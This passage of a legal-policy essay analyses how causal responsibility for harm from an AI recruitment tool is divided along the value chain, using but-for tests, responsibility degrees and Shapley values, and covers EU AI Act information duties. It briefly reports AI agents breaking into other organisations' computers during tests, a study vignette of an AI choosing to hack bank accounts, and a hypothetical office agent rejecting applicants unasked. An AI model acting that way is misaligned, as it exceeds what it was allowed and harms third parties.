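Under the but-for test, a party caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without that party's conduct. The test fails when several faults would each have been enough to cause the outcome. Suppose the laboratory's model, the hiring records and the Canadian company's scoring rule would each have led the tool to reject the same applicant. None of the three firms would then count as having caused the rejection.

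The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the same problem in an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made the difference. They therefore count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some change in the other votes, and they measure responsibility by how many changes that would take:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

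Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would already be decisive and have a degree of 1. For the rejected applicant, two other faults would have to be removed before the remaining one was decisive, so each firm has a degree of 1/3.

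These degrees are not shares of a total. The six winning voters each have a degree of 1, so their degrees add up to 6. The degrees also don't reflect how much each party did. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. Both get the same degree, although most of us would blame the first person more. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the contributions, but then somebody has to decide how much weight to give a contribution such as a set of hiring records.

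The answer also depends on how an investigator describes the events. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) explains that one thing causes another only relative to a causal model, which lists the relevant facts and the rules for how they affect one another, and that there isn't necessarily a right model. Suppose the recruitment tool first drops applicants with low scores and then drops those without recent qualifications. An applicant who would fail both filters never reaches the second. If the investigator's model contains only the two filters and the result, both filters caused the rejection, but if it also contains their order, only the first did. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage, because people can argue openly about which model fits the facts. Such arguments suit a trial, but they are less help to a firm working out its duties before anything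 has gone wrong.

### Dividing twelve rejections among three firms

An authority looking at thousands of applications may prefer figures that add up to the total harm. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, provides them. If the parties join in one at a time, the harm grows by some amount as each one joins. A party's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible joining orders.

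The figures below are invented. They show how many more applicants per 100 are wrongly rejected than if the specialist firm had used fair records, the Canadian company had integrated the model carefully and the employer had kept its review.

| What went wrong | Extra wrongful rejections per 100 applicants |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2 |
| Integration only | 1 |
| Dropped review only | 0 |
| Fine-tuning and integration | 6 |
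| Fine-tuning and dropped review | 5 |
| Integration and dropped review | 2 |
| All three | 12 |

Dropping the review does no harm by itself, because a careful tool leaves the recruiter no extra mistakes to catch, but it makes the other faults worse. Three parties can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Fine-tuning adds | Integration adds | Dropped review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, integration, review | 2 | 4 | 6 |
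| Fine-tuning, review, integration | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Integration, fine-tuning, review | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Integration, review, fine-tuning | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Review, fine-tuning, integration | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Review, integration, fine-tuning | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.67** | **3.67** | **2.67** |

The averages add up to 12, apart from rounding. For any number of parties n, the general formula for party i is:

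share of i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is any group of the other parties, |S| is the number of parties in it, and v is the harm that a group causes. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parties in S join before i.

The but-for test gives very different numbers. With all three faults present, better records alone would have prevented 10 rejections, better integration alone 7, and a proper review alone 6. These add up to 23, almost twice the number of rejections that occurred.

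The difference comes from joint effects. Separately, the three faults cause only 3 rejections in total, so the other 9 come from combinations. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can come from the interaction of several parties' technologies rather than from any single party's decision. The but-for test attributes the whole joint effect to each party involved, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. For example, biased records and careless integration together cause 3 more rejections than they do separately, and the Shapley value assigns 1.5 of these to each firm. Equal division seems fair if we know nothing else about the firms, but it is a convention that nobody could discover by examining the tool.

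There are good reasons for the convention. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) restates a known proof that only the Shapley value meets all three of these conditions: the blame adds up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal blame, and a party's blame depends only on its contributions and never falls when they grow.

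### Who else belongs in the calculation?

The laboratory is missing from these figures, which take its model as given. It could fairly be included, since there would be no tool without a model. If the laboratory counts as a party without whom nothing happens, any group that lacks it causes no rejections, and the shares change:

| Party | Laboratory left out | Laboratory counted | Position under the AI Act |
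|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | None | 4.33 | Provider of the model |
| Specialist firm | 5.67 | 3.50 | No provider duties |
| Canadian company | 3.67 | 2.33 | Provider of the system |
| German employer | 2.67 | 1.83 | Deployer |

The laboratory now has the largest share, although neither its model nor the number of rejections has changed. When the laboratory is added last in the calculation, all 12 rejections appear at that step, so the method attributes them to the laboratory.

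The same reasoning applies to the importer, because this copy would not have reached the employer without it. If the importer and the laboratory both count as indispensable, each gets 3.15 and the specialist firm gets only 2.57. The importer, which checked some documents, would then have contributed more than the specialist firm, which chose the biased records. Few people would accept that result, and since the arithmetic is correct, the fault must lie in the comparison. For the specialist firm, we asked what would have happened if it had used better records, but for the laboratory and the importer, we asked what would have happened if they had not existed.

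It would be fairer to compare the laboratory's actual model with one it would have produced with careful training. If the actual model was no worse, the laboratory's share is zero. The choice of baseline can therefore change the laboratory's share from zero to the largest of any party's.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) use a stricter baseline. When they calculate a group's contribution, they assume that everyone outside the group did their best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop the first car and a 60% chance of failing to stop the second.

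| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both had braked. Both cars did the same thing, but the first gets more of the responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. Applied to AI, this baseline would give larger shares to firms with more power to prevent harm. That has some appeal, but the baseline compares a laboratory's model with the best one the laboratory could have trained, which is a much higher standard than reasonable care.

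If the baseline is reasonable care, we need to know what care each firm owed before we can measure its contribution. For instance, someone must first decide whether the laboratory should have tested for age bias. Contribution measured this way therefore can't be the only basis for assigning duties, because it depends on duties that already exist.

### The shares and the legal roles

The specialist firm contributes the most of the three firms that adapt or use the model, whether or not the laboratory is included. If the laboratory is left out, the specialist firm accounts for almost half of the rejections. Yet it owes no model-provider duties, because it used far less compute than the one-third threshold. The figures are hypothetical, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a little training could have this kind of effect.

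The Canadian company has a smaller share but many more duties. A defender of the AI Act could argue that duties should go to whoever can prevent harm, and that this company is better placed to test the finished tool. That is a good argument, and it means the Shapley value is the wrong measure for assigning duties. Shares must add up to 100% when parties divide a bill, but two firms can each have a full duty to prevent the same rejection.

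Lawmakers deciding who should have a duty would learn more from the but-for figures of 10, 7 and 6, which are the numbers of rejections each firm could prevent while the others behaved as they did. On these figures, there is a case for giving all three firms a duty, and it is strongest for the specialist firm. Even perfect work by the Canadian company would leave 5 wrongful rejections per 100 applicants.

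If two firms' faults are each sufficient to cause the harm, neither firm can prevent it alone, so a lawmaker who looked only at the but-for figures would give neither a duty. The degree of responsibility helps here because it would be 1/2 for each firm, so neither would be overlooked.

### An improvement that does harm

A party can also contribute to harm by improving its product. In Schnurr's hospital case, the update to the risk-estimating system makes it more accurate for elderly people but may disrupt the ward alarm system that relies on its estimates. The alarm system has tight limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to limit false alarms. A third vendor's system uses the alarm system's output to help manage beds and discharges.

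Suppose the alarm sounds too late for a patient whose estimated risk has fallen. Without the update, the alarm would have sounded in time, so the update was a cause. It would also have sounded in time if the ward system had handled the new estimates correctly, or if the hospital had not connected the two systems or had tested the connection again. All three parties have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value would assign each a third of the harm if the harm arose only from their three contributions combined.

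None of this establishes who should have acted differently. The first vendor followed a plan it had declared in advance, and its new estimates were better, so it would be perverse to discourage the update. The hospital chose to connect the systems and may be the only party that knows about all of them, so it seems the natural one to test them together. But that argument is based on the hospital's knowledge and control, and would be just as good if its causal share were half as large. Schnurr does not think it is obvious how to divide responsibility between the vendors and whoever runs the combined system.

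### Rerunning a failure

Measuring a party's causal contribution means finding out what would have happened if that party had acted differently. Engineers who study teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) have an unusual advantage because they can often rerun a task with one step changed.

Reading the logs of a failure is a much less reliable way to identify its cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and had people label the agent and step responsible. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the collection has 184 logs, and experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Strong reasoning models at the time, such as OpenAI's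 o1, were not good enough for practical use.

The need for several rounds suggests that the answers were not always clear. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have more than one valid explanation and that scores are low largely because only one is accepted. When its experiments allowed for several expert views, modern models' explanations matched human ones much better. The models may therefore be better at explaining failures than the low scores suggested, but even better software may not identify a single responsible party.

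*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that goes beyond reading logs by rerunning a chosen step many times and measuring how the results change. The method estimates Shapley values to account for interactions between steps. So far, the evidence for it comes from artificial cases in which the researchers already knew the cause.

A successful rerun may also identify the best remedy for a problem rather than its origin. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if changing the step it identifies prevents the failure, and warns that this step need not be the earliest cause. In the recruitment case, restoring the employer's review might prevent half the rejections, even though the recruiter had nothing to do with the bias in the records.

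The recruitment case would be much harder to rerun than a failed agent task. To replace the table's invented figures with measured ones, an investigator would need a second version of the specialist firm's fine-tuned model, this time tuned on fair records, as well as a carefully integrated version of the tool and recruiters to review the results. The investigator would then have to try all eight combinations on the same applicants and decide which applicants deserved to go through. Each additional party would double the number of combinations. *AME* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit in markets for generative AI, acknowledges this doubling but argues that the structure of AI pipelines keeps the work feasible. It calculates shares within each stage and passes them back to earlier stages, weighted by each stage's importance. It also reduces the shares of contributors whose work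 has no independent value, using settings chosen by comparing results with human judgments. An employer's failure to review results does no harm alone, so the employer's share under such a rule could be very different from its ordinary Shapley value.

### Tracing a model's history

A less demanding approach is to trace how each stage of training affected the model. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how a model would have behaved without a particular stage, accounting for details such as the learning rate. If this worked on the recruitment model, it could help separate the effects of the laboratory's training from those of the specialist firm's. The paper recommends using the results within a broader audit, which is sensible because the model's behaviour only partly determines how the finished tool treats applicants.

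Good records of which model a system came from and who changed it would at least show whom to investigate. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table that scores each party on each kind of responsibility for each harmful event. The paper adds that even without full records, an investigator could still fill in the table by identifying the parties. But those scores would not rest on evidence of what each party caused, so they would be little better than legal roles as a measure of causal contribution.

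Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, explains that tracing a failure to its source is difficult because AI supply chains lack the modularity that helps people isolate failures in other industries. A mechanic can remove a faulty brake and test it on a bench, but nobody can remove hiring records from a model fine-tuned on them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, but cautions that recording a downstream firm as the owner does not make it responsible for layers it can't control. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) makes a similar point about people working with AI. It describes research in which AI seemed to have little influence on people's broad goals but more on their small decisions, sometimes without their noticing. For example, a recruiter might choose whom to interview while an AI tool determines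 whose application she reads first. The paper argues that a record of these influences can't settle who is responsible when the judgment does harm.

### How people divide the blame

Courts may rely on common sense when they can't measure each party's contribution, so it matters how ordinary people judge these cases. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), people in the UK and US read short stories in which a user gives an AI an instruction and the AI hacks into bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100.

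People distinguished cause from blame. When the user had ordered the hacking, people gave the AI an average rating of 62 for causing the losses and 47 for blame. They gave the user 82 for cause and 87 for blame.

The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In one version, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the user an average rating of 51 as a cause. Another group read a version in which the user did the same thing, but the AI was described as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans. The user's average rating in that group was 25. Adding a developer who had neglected safety tests also lowered the user's ratings, but not the AI's. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could rate one party higher without rating another lower.

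These were reactions to one fictional crime, and a judge who has heard weeks of evidence may do better. Still, the results suggest that a firm in a long value chain could benefit from mentioning as many of the other firms as possible.

### Whether duties should follow the measurements

Even a perfect causal measure would leave out what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame with the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, though none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that was his chance of firing the fatal shot as far as he knew. An investigator can also calculate blame from what a party should have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's well-documented side effects would get a high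 degree of blame for a patient's death. The specialist firm is in a similar position if it never checked its records for age bias, since such bias is a well-known risk. But that conclusion depends on a standard of care, which no causal measure provides.

Using shares to set penalties could also reward the wrong behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that under the Shapley value, a party can get more blame after changing its conduct in a way that improves the overall result. In the recruitment example, suppose the specialist firm switches to records that cause 5 wrongful rejections alone instead of 2, but combine less badly with the other two faults, so the total falls from 12 to 11. If the other figures stay the same, the firm's share rises from 5.67 to 6.33. A firm that paid according to its share would keep the old records, and one more applicant in every hundred would be wrongly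 rejected.

Triantafyllou and colleagues offer a method that avoids this problem but leaves some of the blame unassigned. That is a reasonable tradeoff if the aim is to encourage better conduct, but it is less attractive for an injured person who needs compensation from somebody.

Someone must also lose out when evidence is missing. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that a party should never get more blame just because an investigator is uncertain about what it did. This protects the innocent, but in a value chain it would also favour a firm that kept no records of its training data. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) prefers a model based on American law on cleaning up polluted sites, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. It treats the difficulty of proving shares as a problem of evidence, since the companies have information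 that the injured person lacks.

The second approach seems better for duties. The specialist firm knows which records it used and could keep a copy, whereas a rejected applicant can't reconstruct them. A law could require the firm to keep those records and test the effect of its fine-tuning, even if no one has established whether its share of the harm was 5.67 or 3.5. After an incident, when there is an actual tool to examine, an authority could use causal measurements to decide which firm to investigate first and how serious a breach was.

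## Whether the parties can get the information their roles require

The Canadian company must show that its recruitment tool meets the AI Act's requirements, but the laboratory trained the model and the specialist firm chose the hiring records. The German employer must oversee a tool whose workings it can't inspect. The firms can fulfil these roles only if each can get enough information from the others. The Act contains several duties to pass information along the value chain, but most of them end while firms still need information.

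| What a firm needs to know | Who knows | What the Act makes that party share |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian company: does the original model rate older people lower? | Laboratory, if it has tested for this | A description of the model and its training data, with no express duty to include test results by age |
| Canadian company: did the hiring records favour younger people? | Specialist firm | The "necessary" information, as the two firms define it in a written agreement |
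| Employer: how accurate is the tool for older applicants? | Canadian company | Accuracy for particular groups, "when appropriate" |
| Canadian company: do recruiters still read the rejections? | Employer | Relevant data on the tool's performance and any serious incident, but no express duty to report that the review has stopped |
| Canadian company: do other tools built on this model have the same fault? | Laboratory and other tool makers | Nothing specific, unless a contract requires it |

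### What the laboratory must describe

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into an AI system. It must give those firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable-use policy;
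- its release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integrating it;
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it, and how the provider curated them.

Most of the information required by Annex XII helps an engineer connect the model to a product. Annex XI, which lists what the laboratory must document for authorities, includes any methods used to detect biases in the data, but Annex XII does not. An authority can therefore find out how the laboratory looked for bias, while the company that has to test the recruitment tool has no express right to that information.

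Teichmann compares the documentation to a model card, a standard model summary that researchers proposed in 2019, and expects the documentation to give integrators what they need to manage their own risks. But the model card he describes includes known failures and how the model performs for different groups of people, and Annex XII mentions neither. The Canadian company could argue that the general duty to explain the model's limitations covers both. The laboratory could reply that it can't describe its model's limitations for every possible use.

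It is also unclear who can demand the documents. The specialist firm is the laboratory's customer but doesn't build AI systems, so read literally, this article doesn't require the laboratory to give it anything. The Canadian company builds an AI system but may never have dealt with the laboratory. If the laboratory publishes its model under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare these documents for anyone, unless the model has systemic risk.

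### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is meant to fill such gaps for high-risk systems from December 2027. The system's provider and each component supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can fully comply with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list of components and made breaches punishable by fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported these changes during the negotiations.

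However, the fines may not apply to every supplier. The European Union's amended text sets penalties for breaches by "providers and operators", and a firm that only supplies a component is neither. If the specialist firm refused to sign an agreement, an authority might be able to fine only the Canadian company.

Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need an agreement. If the Canadian company uses such a tool to read CVs and it misreads older qualifications, the company has to discover this itself. The exception does not cover general-purpose models. Oddly, a laboratory that publishes its model's weights doesn't have to provide the Annex XII documents but still needs a written agreement with each provider that uses the model in a high-risk system, including firms that downloaded it without telling the laboratory.

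*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes two ways to organise these agreements. The Canadian company could make one with every supplier, including the laboratory, or only with the specialist firm, which would get the necessary information from the laboratory. The Act's wording suggests the first approach, but Schnurr prefers the second because a firm can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify.

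Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This is practical, but in the recruitment case it would exempt the laboratory. The specialist firm would have to rely on its own contract with the laboratory, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act contains little about that step. If the firm had accepted the laboratory's standard terms, it might have no right to request more information. The direct supplier could also be a cloud platform that hosts hundreds of models and has little information about any of them. CERRE (2025) calls these platforms influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

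Even a supplier that falls under Article 25(4) can refuse a request for information that the provider doesn't need for a particular duty. Schnurr suggests that the more a component affects the system's risks, the more the provider should be able to ask about it. This is sensible but partly circular, since the Canadian company may need the information to find out how much the hiring records affect the risks. Voluntary model contract terms from the AI Office could settle some of these points in advance, but they were still only a possibility when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

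### What the employer receives and sends back

The employer receives instructions for use but has no general right to see the technical file, which the Canadian company keeps for authorities. Article 13 requires the instructions to explain the tool's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and logging. They must include accuracy for particular groups only when appropriate, and a company that had never collected applicants' ages might decide that it wasn't.

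The employer may also have to explain the tool to others. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. These probably include many job rejections. If the tool shows only that an applicant scored 41 and the cut-off was 50, the employer can repeat those numbers but can't explain why someone with twenty years of experience scored 41.

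Information travels back up the value chain through logs and reports. The employer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These might include each applicant's score and whether a recruiter opened the application. But if the tool sends applications to a model over the internet, another company's servers may hold the records of what the model received and answered. Schnurr notes that the system's provider typically can't see those records. Six months may also be too short to reveal a pattern at an employer that hires only a few people a year.

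After a serious incident, the Canadian company must report it to the authorities and investigate. Schnurr finds no matching duty for the company's suppliers to help, apart from whatever Article 25(4) covers. He recommends that agreements require suppliers to volunteer some information, such as a change to a model, because the customer may not know to ask. For other matters, such as a complaint about one rejection, the customer should ask for the information.

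The Canadian company would not learn about faults in its competitors' tools from agreements of this kind, but it might from public databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Schnurr points out that existing databases rely largely on reports from users, and suggests that the industry build a shared one, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. Examples of unfair rankings would still be hard to collect, because a rejected applicant seldom learns who else applied or how they scored.

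### How much developers disclose

The best figures on disclosure come from an annual index of what developers publish about their main models. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six themselves.

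| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though changes to the indicators and the companies may explain part of the fall. But some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. A firm modifying a model trained with that much compute would become a provider at one third of that amount, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the firm could not estimate the original model's compute, it would have to use the Commission's fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and would become a provider after about a sixth as much training.

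Companies disclosed least about training data, compute, and what happens to a model after its release. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a good score is less informative, and the Canadian company can't correct for this without knowing the overlap.

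Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act lets a company give documents to customers privately, and the index doesn't measure what those customers receive, so a low score is not evidence that the company broke the Act. Still, the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that either business customers demand information or such companies see disclosure as a selling point.

Developers that published their models' weights were not always open about other information. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Anyone can test a model with published weights, which helps the Canadian company, but the company can't tell from the weights which training texts led the model to prefer younger applicants.

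### Bargaining for more

A customer that finds the documents inadequate can try to negotiate. Schnurr reports that firms building on other companies' AI are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties. He doesn't say how many ask or what answers they get. He discussed drafts with companies, regulators and civil-society groups, so his account is better evidence of their concerns than of what their contracts contain.

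He thinks market pressure should help, because a company that needs to comply will prefer suppliers that help it do so. That works if the best-documented model is also good enough for the product. But several developers of the most capable models are in the middle group, so a tool maker may have to choose between performance and documentation. The Canadian company didn't choose the model, because the specialist firm had already chosen it.

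Schnurr accepts that unequal power and information can prevent a fair agreement, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when it matters most, after a serious incident. The supplier's lawyers could then have good reason to tell a small tool maker as little as possible. The parties would be safer agreeing before the sale on a contact person, a deadline for replies and what happens if the supplier doesn't answer. A large customer can probably get such terms, but a small one may need the AI Office's model terms to support its request.

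### Terms that forbid high-risk use

A supplier can also avoid the duty to help by forbidding high-risk use. If a small software firm builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chat system whose terms prohibit use in recruitment, the exemption in Article 25(2) can leave the firm with a provider's duties but no right under that paragraph to the chat company's help. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 85* reproduces the lawmakers' general aim that providers of general-purpose systems should "closely cooperate" with providers of high-risk systems, but the recital allows exceptions.

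Such a prohibition gives the software firm fair warning if the firm could read it before buying access and choose another supplier. A company that designed its system for office correspondence shouldn't have to prepare for a conformity assessment in hiring just because one customer ignored the terms.

The same clause can shift the duty unfairly if the chat company benefits from the use it forbids. The company could prohibit ranking applicants in its terms while advertising to personnel departments and collecting fees from customers who do it. The clause is easy to add, and large customers could negotiate an exception. If most suppliers added such a clause, small firms would have the full duties of a provider and the least information to meet them with.

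Article 25(4) has no such exemption, but Schnurr proposes letting suppliers exclude high-risk use there too. The exclusion would fail if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and either its conduct or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and accepted it. Marketing the product for use in hiring would be good evidence that it did.

This is a sensible test, but it could reward a supplier for not checking how customers use its system. A better rule would also count what the supplier should have known, as Thompson does for executives. A company can notice that an account called "CV Ranker" sends it thousands of applications a day without reading every customer's requests. Terms that permit use in hiring if a person reviews each decision should not qualify for the exemption, because the supplier has still accepted the high-risk use, though conditionally.

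A developer's terms can shift even more responsibility to another firm when they exclude a whole market. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU and another firm builds it into a product for sale there anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider. The firm would then have to document the model even though it didn't train it.

A compromise would let suppliers refuse custom work, such as special tests or access for auditors, for uses they have forbidden, but still require them to disclose serious faults they already know about. Disclosing these faults would take little effort, and the applicants never agreed to the terms that forbid those uses.

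### The developers' reply

Developers have good reasons not to share everything. They could help an attacker by listing a model's weaknesses, or a competitor by disclosing details of its training. Article 53(1)(b) and recital 88 protect trade secrets, and Schnurr notes that suppliers may regard even a component's test results as commercially sensitive. The specialist firm's hiring records also contain many other people's personal data.

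Schnurr would match the method of sharing to the sensitivity of the information. Suppliers could publish general descriptions, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. A third party could examine the hiring records for age bias and give the Canadian company only the result. The two firms could arrange this by contract. But Article 25(4) is about helping the provider, so Schnurr thinks the Commission would need to explain when a supplier could satisfy it by reporting to an authority instead.

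For some kinds of bias, firms may be able to share only results, not the underlying data. The amended Act allows firms, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect bias, but forbids them to give other parties access to those data. Age is not in that category, so the rule wouldn't prevent the specialist firm from sharing applicants' ages, though ordinary data-protection law might.

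Schnurr accepts that developers with many customers may be unable to monitor every use of their products. Some suppliers don't even know they are suppliers. If the recruitment tool looks up a foreign qualification on a public website while scoring an applicant, the website's owner doesn't know it is contributing to a hiring decision. A written agreement with the owner is hardly feasible, but the website isn't open-source, so it doesn't clearly fall under the exception.

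Answering questions costs money too. A laboratory with thousands of customers could receive so many vague requests that its answers to the important ones are delayed. Schnurr warns that if the duties seem excessive or uncertain, suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk providers, including those in medicine.

These objections are strong against requiring a laboratory to search for every use of its model, but weaker against requiring it to answer a specific question from a known customer. The laboratory could test its model for age bias once and send the same results to everyone who asked. The results would reveal no training data and be of very little use to an attacker.

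The Canadian company can in principle test the finished tool itself, as Schnurr agrees and the laboratory might point out. But if the test showed that older applicants scored lower, the company would still not know whether to demand better hiring records from the specialist firm or look for a different model.

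## Roles when an AI agent does what no party intended

The firms in the recruitment case know that their tool sorts job applicants, so they know what to ask each other about. Firms dealing with an AI agent may not. An agent is an AI system that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, such as email or a web browser, with little human supervision. Its user chooses the goal but often not the steps.

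The AI Act's roles are hard to apply when an agent does what no party intended, because those roles depend on decisions people make beforehand. A provider decides what its system is for and then decides to put it on the market. But an agent can end up doing high-risk work that nobody chose for it. It can also do harm before it reaches the market. In 2026, agents from several laboratories broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

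### A purpose that nobody chose

Suppose the German employer buys a general office agent and tells it to clear the backlog in the personnel department's inbox. The inbox contains 300 job applications, which the agent scores before sending 250 rejections. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but neither the supplier nor the employer intended the agent to do it.

Under Article 25(1)(c), a firm becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Schnurr considers this rule "not well-suited" to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because no firm has deliberately chosen the high-risk use. Both the employer and the supplier can say that they changed nothing. The agent can't be the provider, since only people and organisations can hold a role.

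It is also hard to establish that the office agent's purpose has changed, because a general-purpose system that isn't high-risk has no conformity assessment to compare its use against. When a customer adapts a recruitment tool, by contrast, an inspector can check whether the vendor's assessment covers the new use. Schnurr wants the AI Office to explain how to divide responsibility between an agent's provider and the firm whose environment it acts in, but doesn't propose a division.

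Responsibility could depend on who gave the agent its powers. The employer let it read the inbox and send messages, and the supplier decided whether it had to ask a person before rejecting anyone. Either could have prevented the rejections, even without predicting them.

Agents are hard to predict because they can be good at most of a job and very bad at the rest. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office vending machine. It found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but sold metal cubes below cost. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A company might accept such errors from an agent running a vending machine, but not from one that answers job applicants.

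### The Commission's draft guidance

The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would solve part of the problem by treating high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's purpose unless the provider excludes them. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the exclusion must appear throughout the provider's material, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if that material indicated that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that advertised its agent to HR departments could not exclude recruitment just by forbidding it in its terms.

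The rule would help the applicants because nobody would have to decide who changed the agent's purpose. It could burden suppliers, though, because a capable office agent could foreseeably rank applicants, mark exams or assess borrowers. A supplier might have to restrict what its agent can do to stay out of the high-risk category, which may be a reasonable requirement.

Under the draft, connected systems are also assessed as a whole. An employer might have one agent summarise applications, a second compare the summaries with the job description and a third write the replies. Each task looks clerical, but together the agents select applicants. Assessing them together stops a firm from avoiding the high-risk duties by dividing the selection among several agents.

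It doesn't settle who the provider of the combination is. As with the hospital's connected systems, the firm that joined the agents seems the natural choice if it did so deliberately. If an agent finds and recruits the other agents by itself, there may be no such firm.

The guidance was still a draft when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote about it, after the Council approved the Act's amendments on 29 June 2026. Suppliers can use the draft to guess what the Commission thinks, but they can't treat it as settled.

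### Regulating agents while they work

Gardhouse and colleagues think the difficulty extends beyond one article to the Act's overall approach. They think it assumes that people can define a system's limits at release, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that clear roles can divide the responsibility. A CV-ranking tool roughly fits these assumptions, but an agent that works for weeks with changing tools and information does not.

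They give the example of accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and providers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. This works for a system that recognises images, because a tester can count the mistakes, but it works badly for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where sensible officials could disagree about the right decision. The provider could still publish a number, but it might not help a housing office decide whether to trust the agent.

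They also argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the parties, because some risks arise only when someone connects a model to particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting. Firms therefore have to keep managing the risks while the agent is in use.

Gardhouse and colleagues draw three lessons for lawmakers. Rules about individual models and systems will probably miss risks that come from how people deploy agents. Requiring providers to disclose information won't fix fragmented responsibility. Regulators who check only occasionally lack the means to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. Acting on the last lesson would be expensive, as they recognise, because governments already struggle to pay for the expertise they need. A cheaper first step would be to require the firm running an agent to monitor it and be able to stop it.

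### Before a model reaches the market

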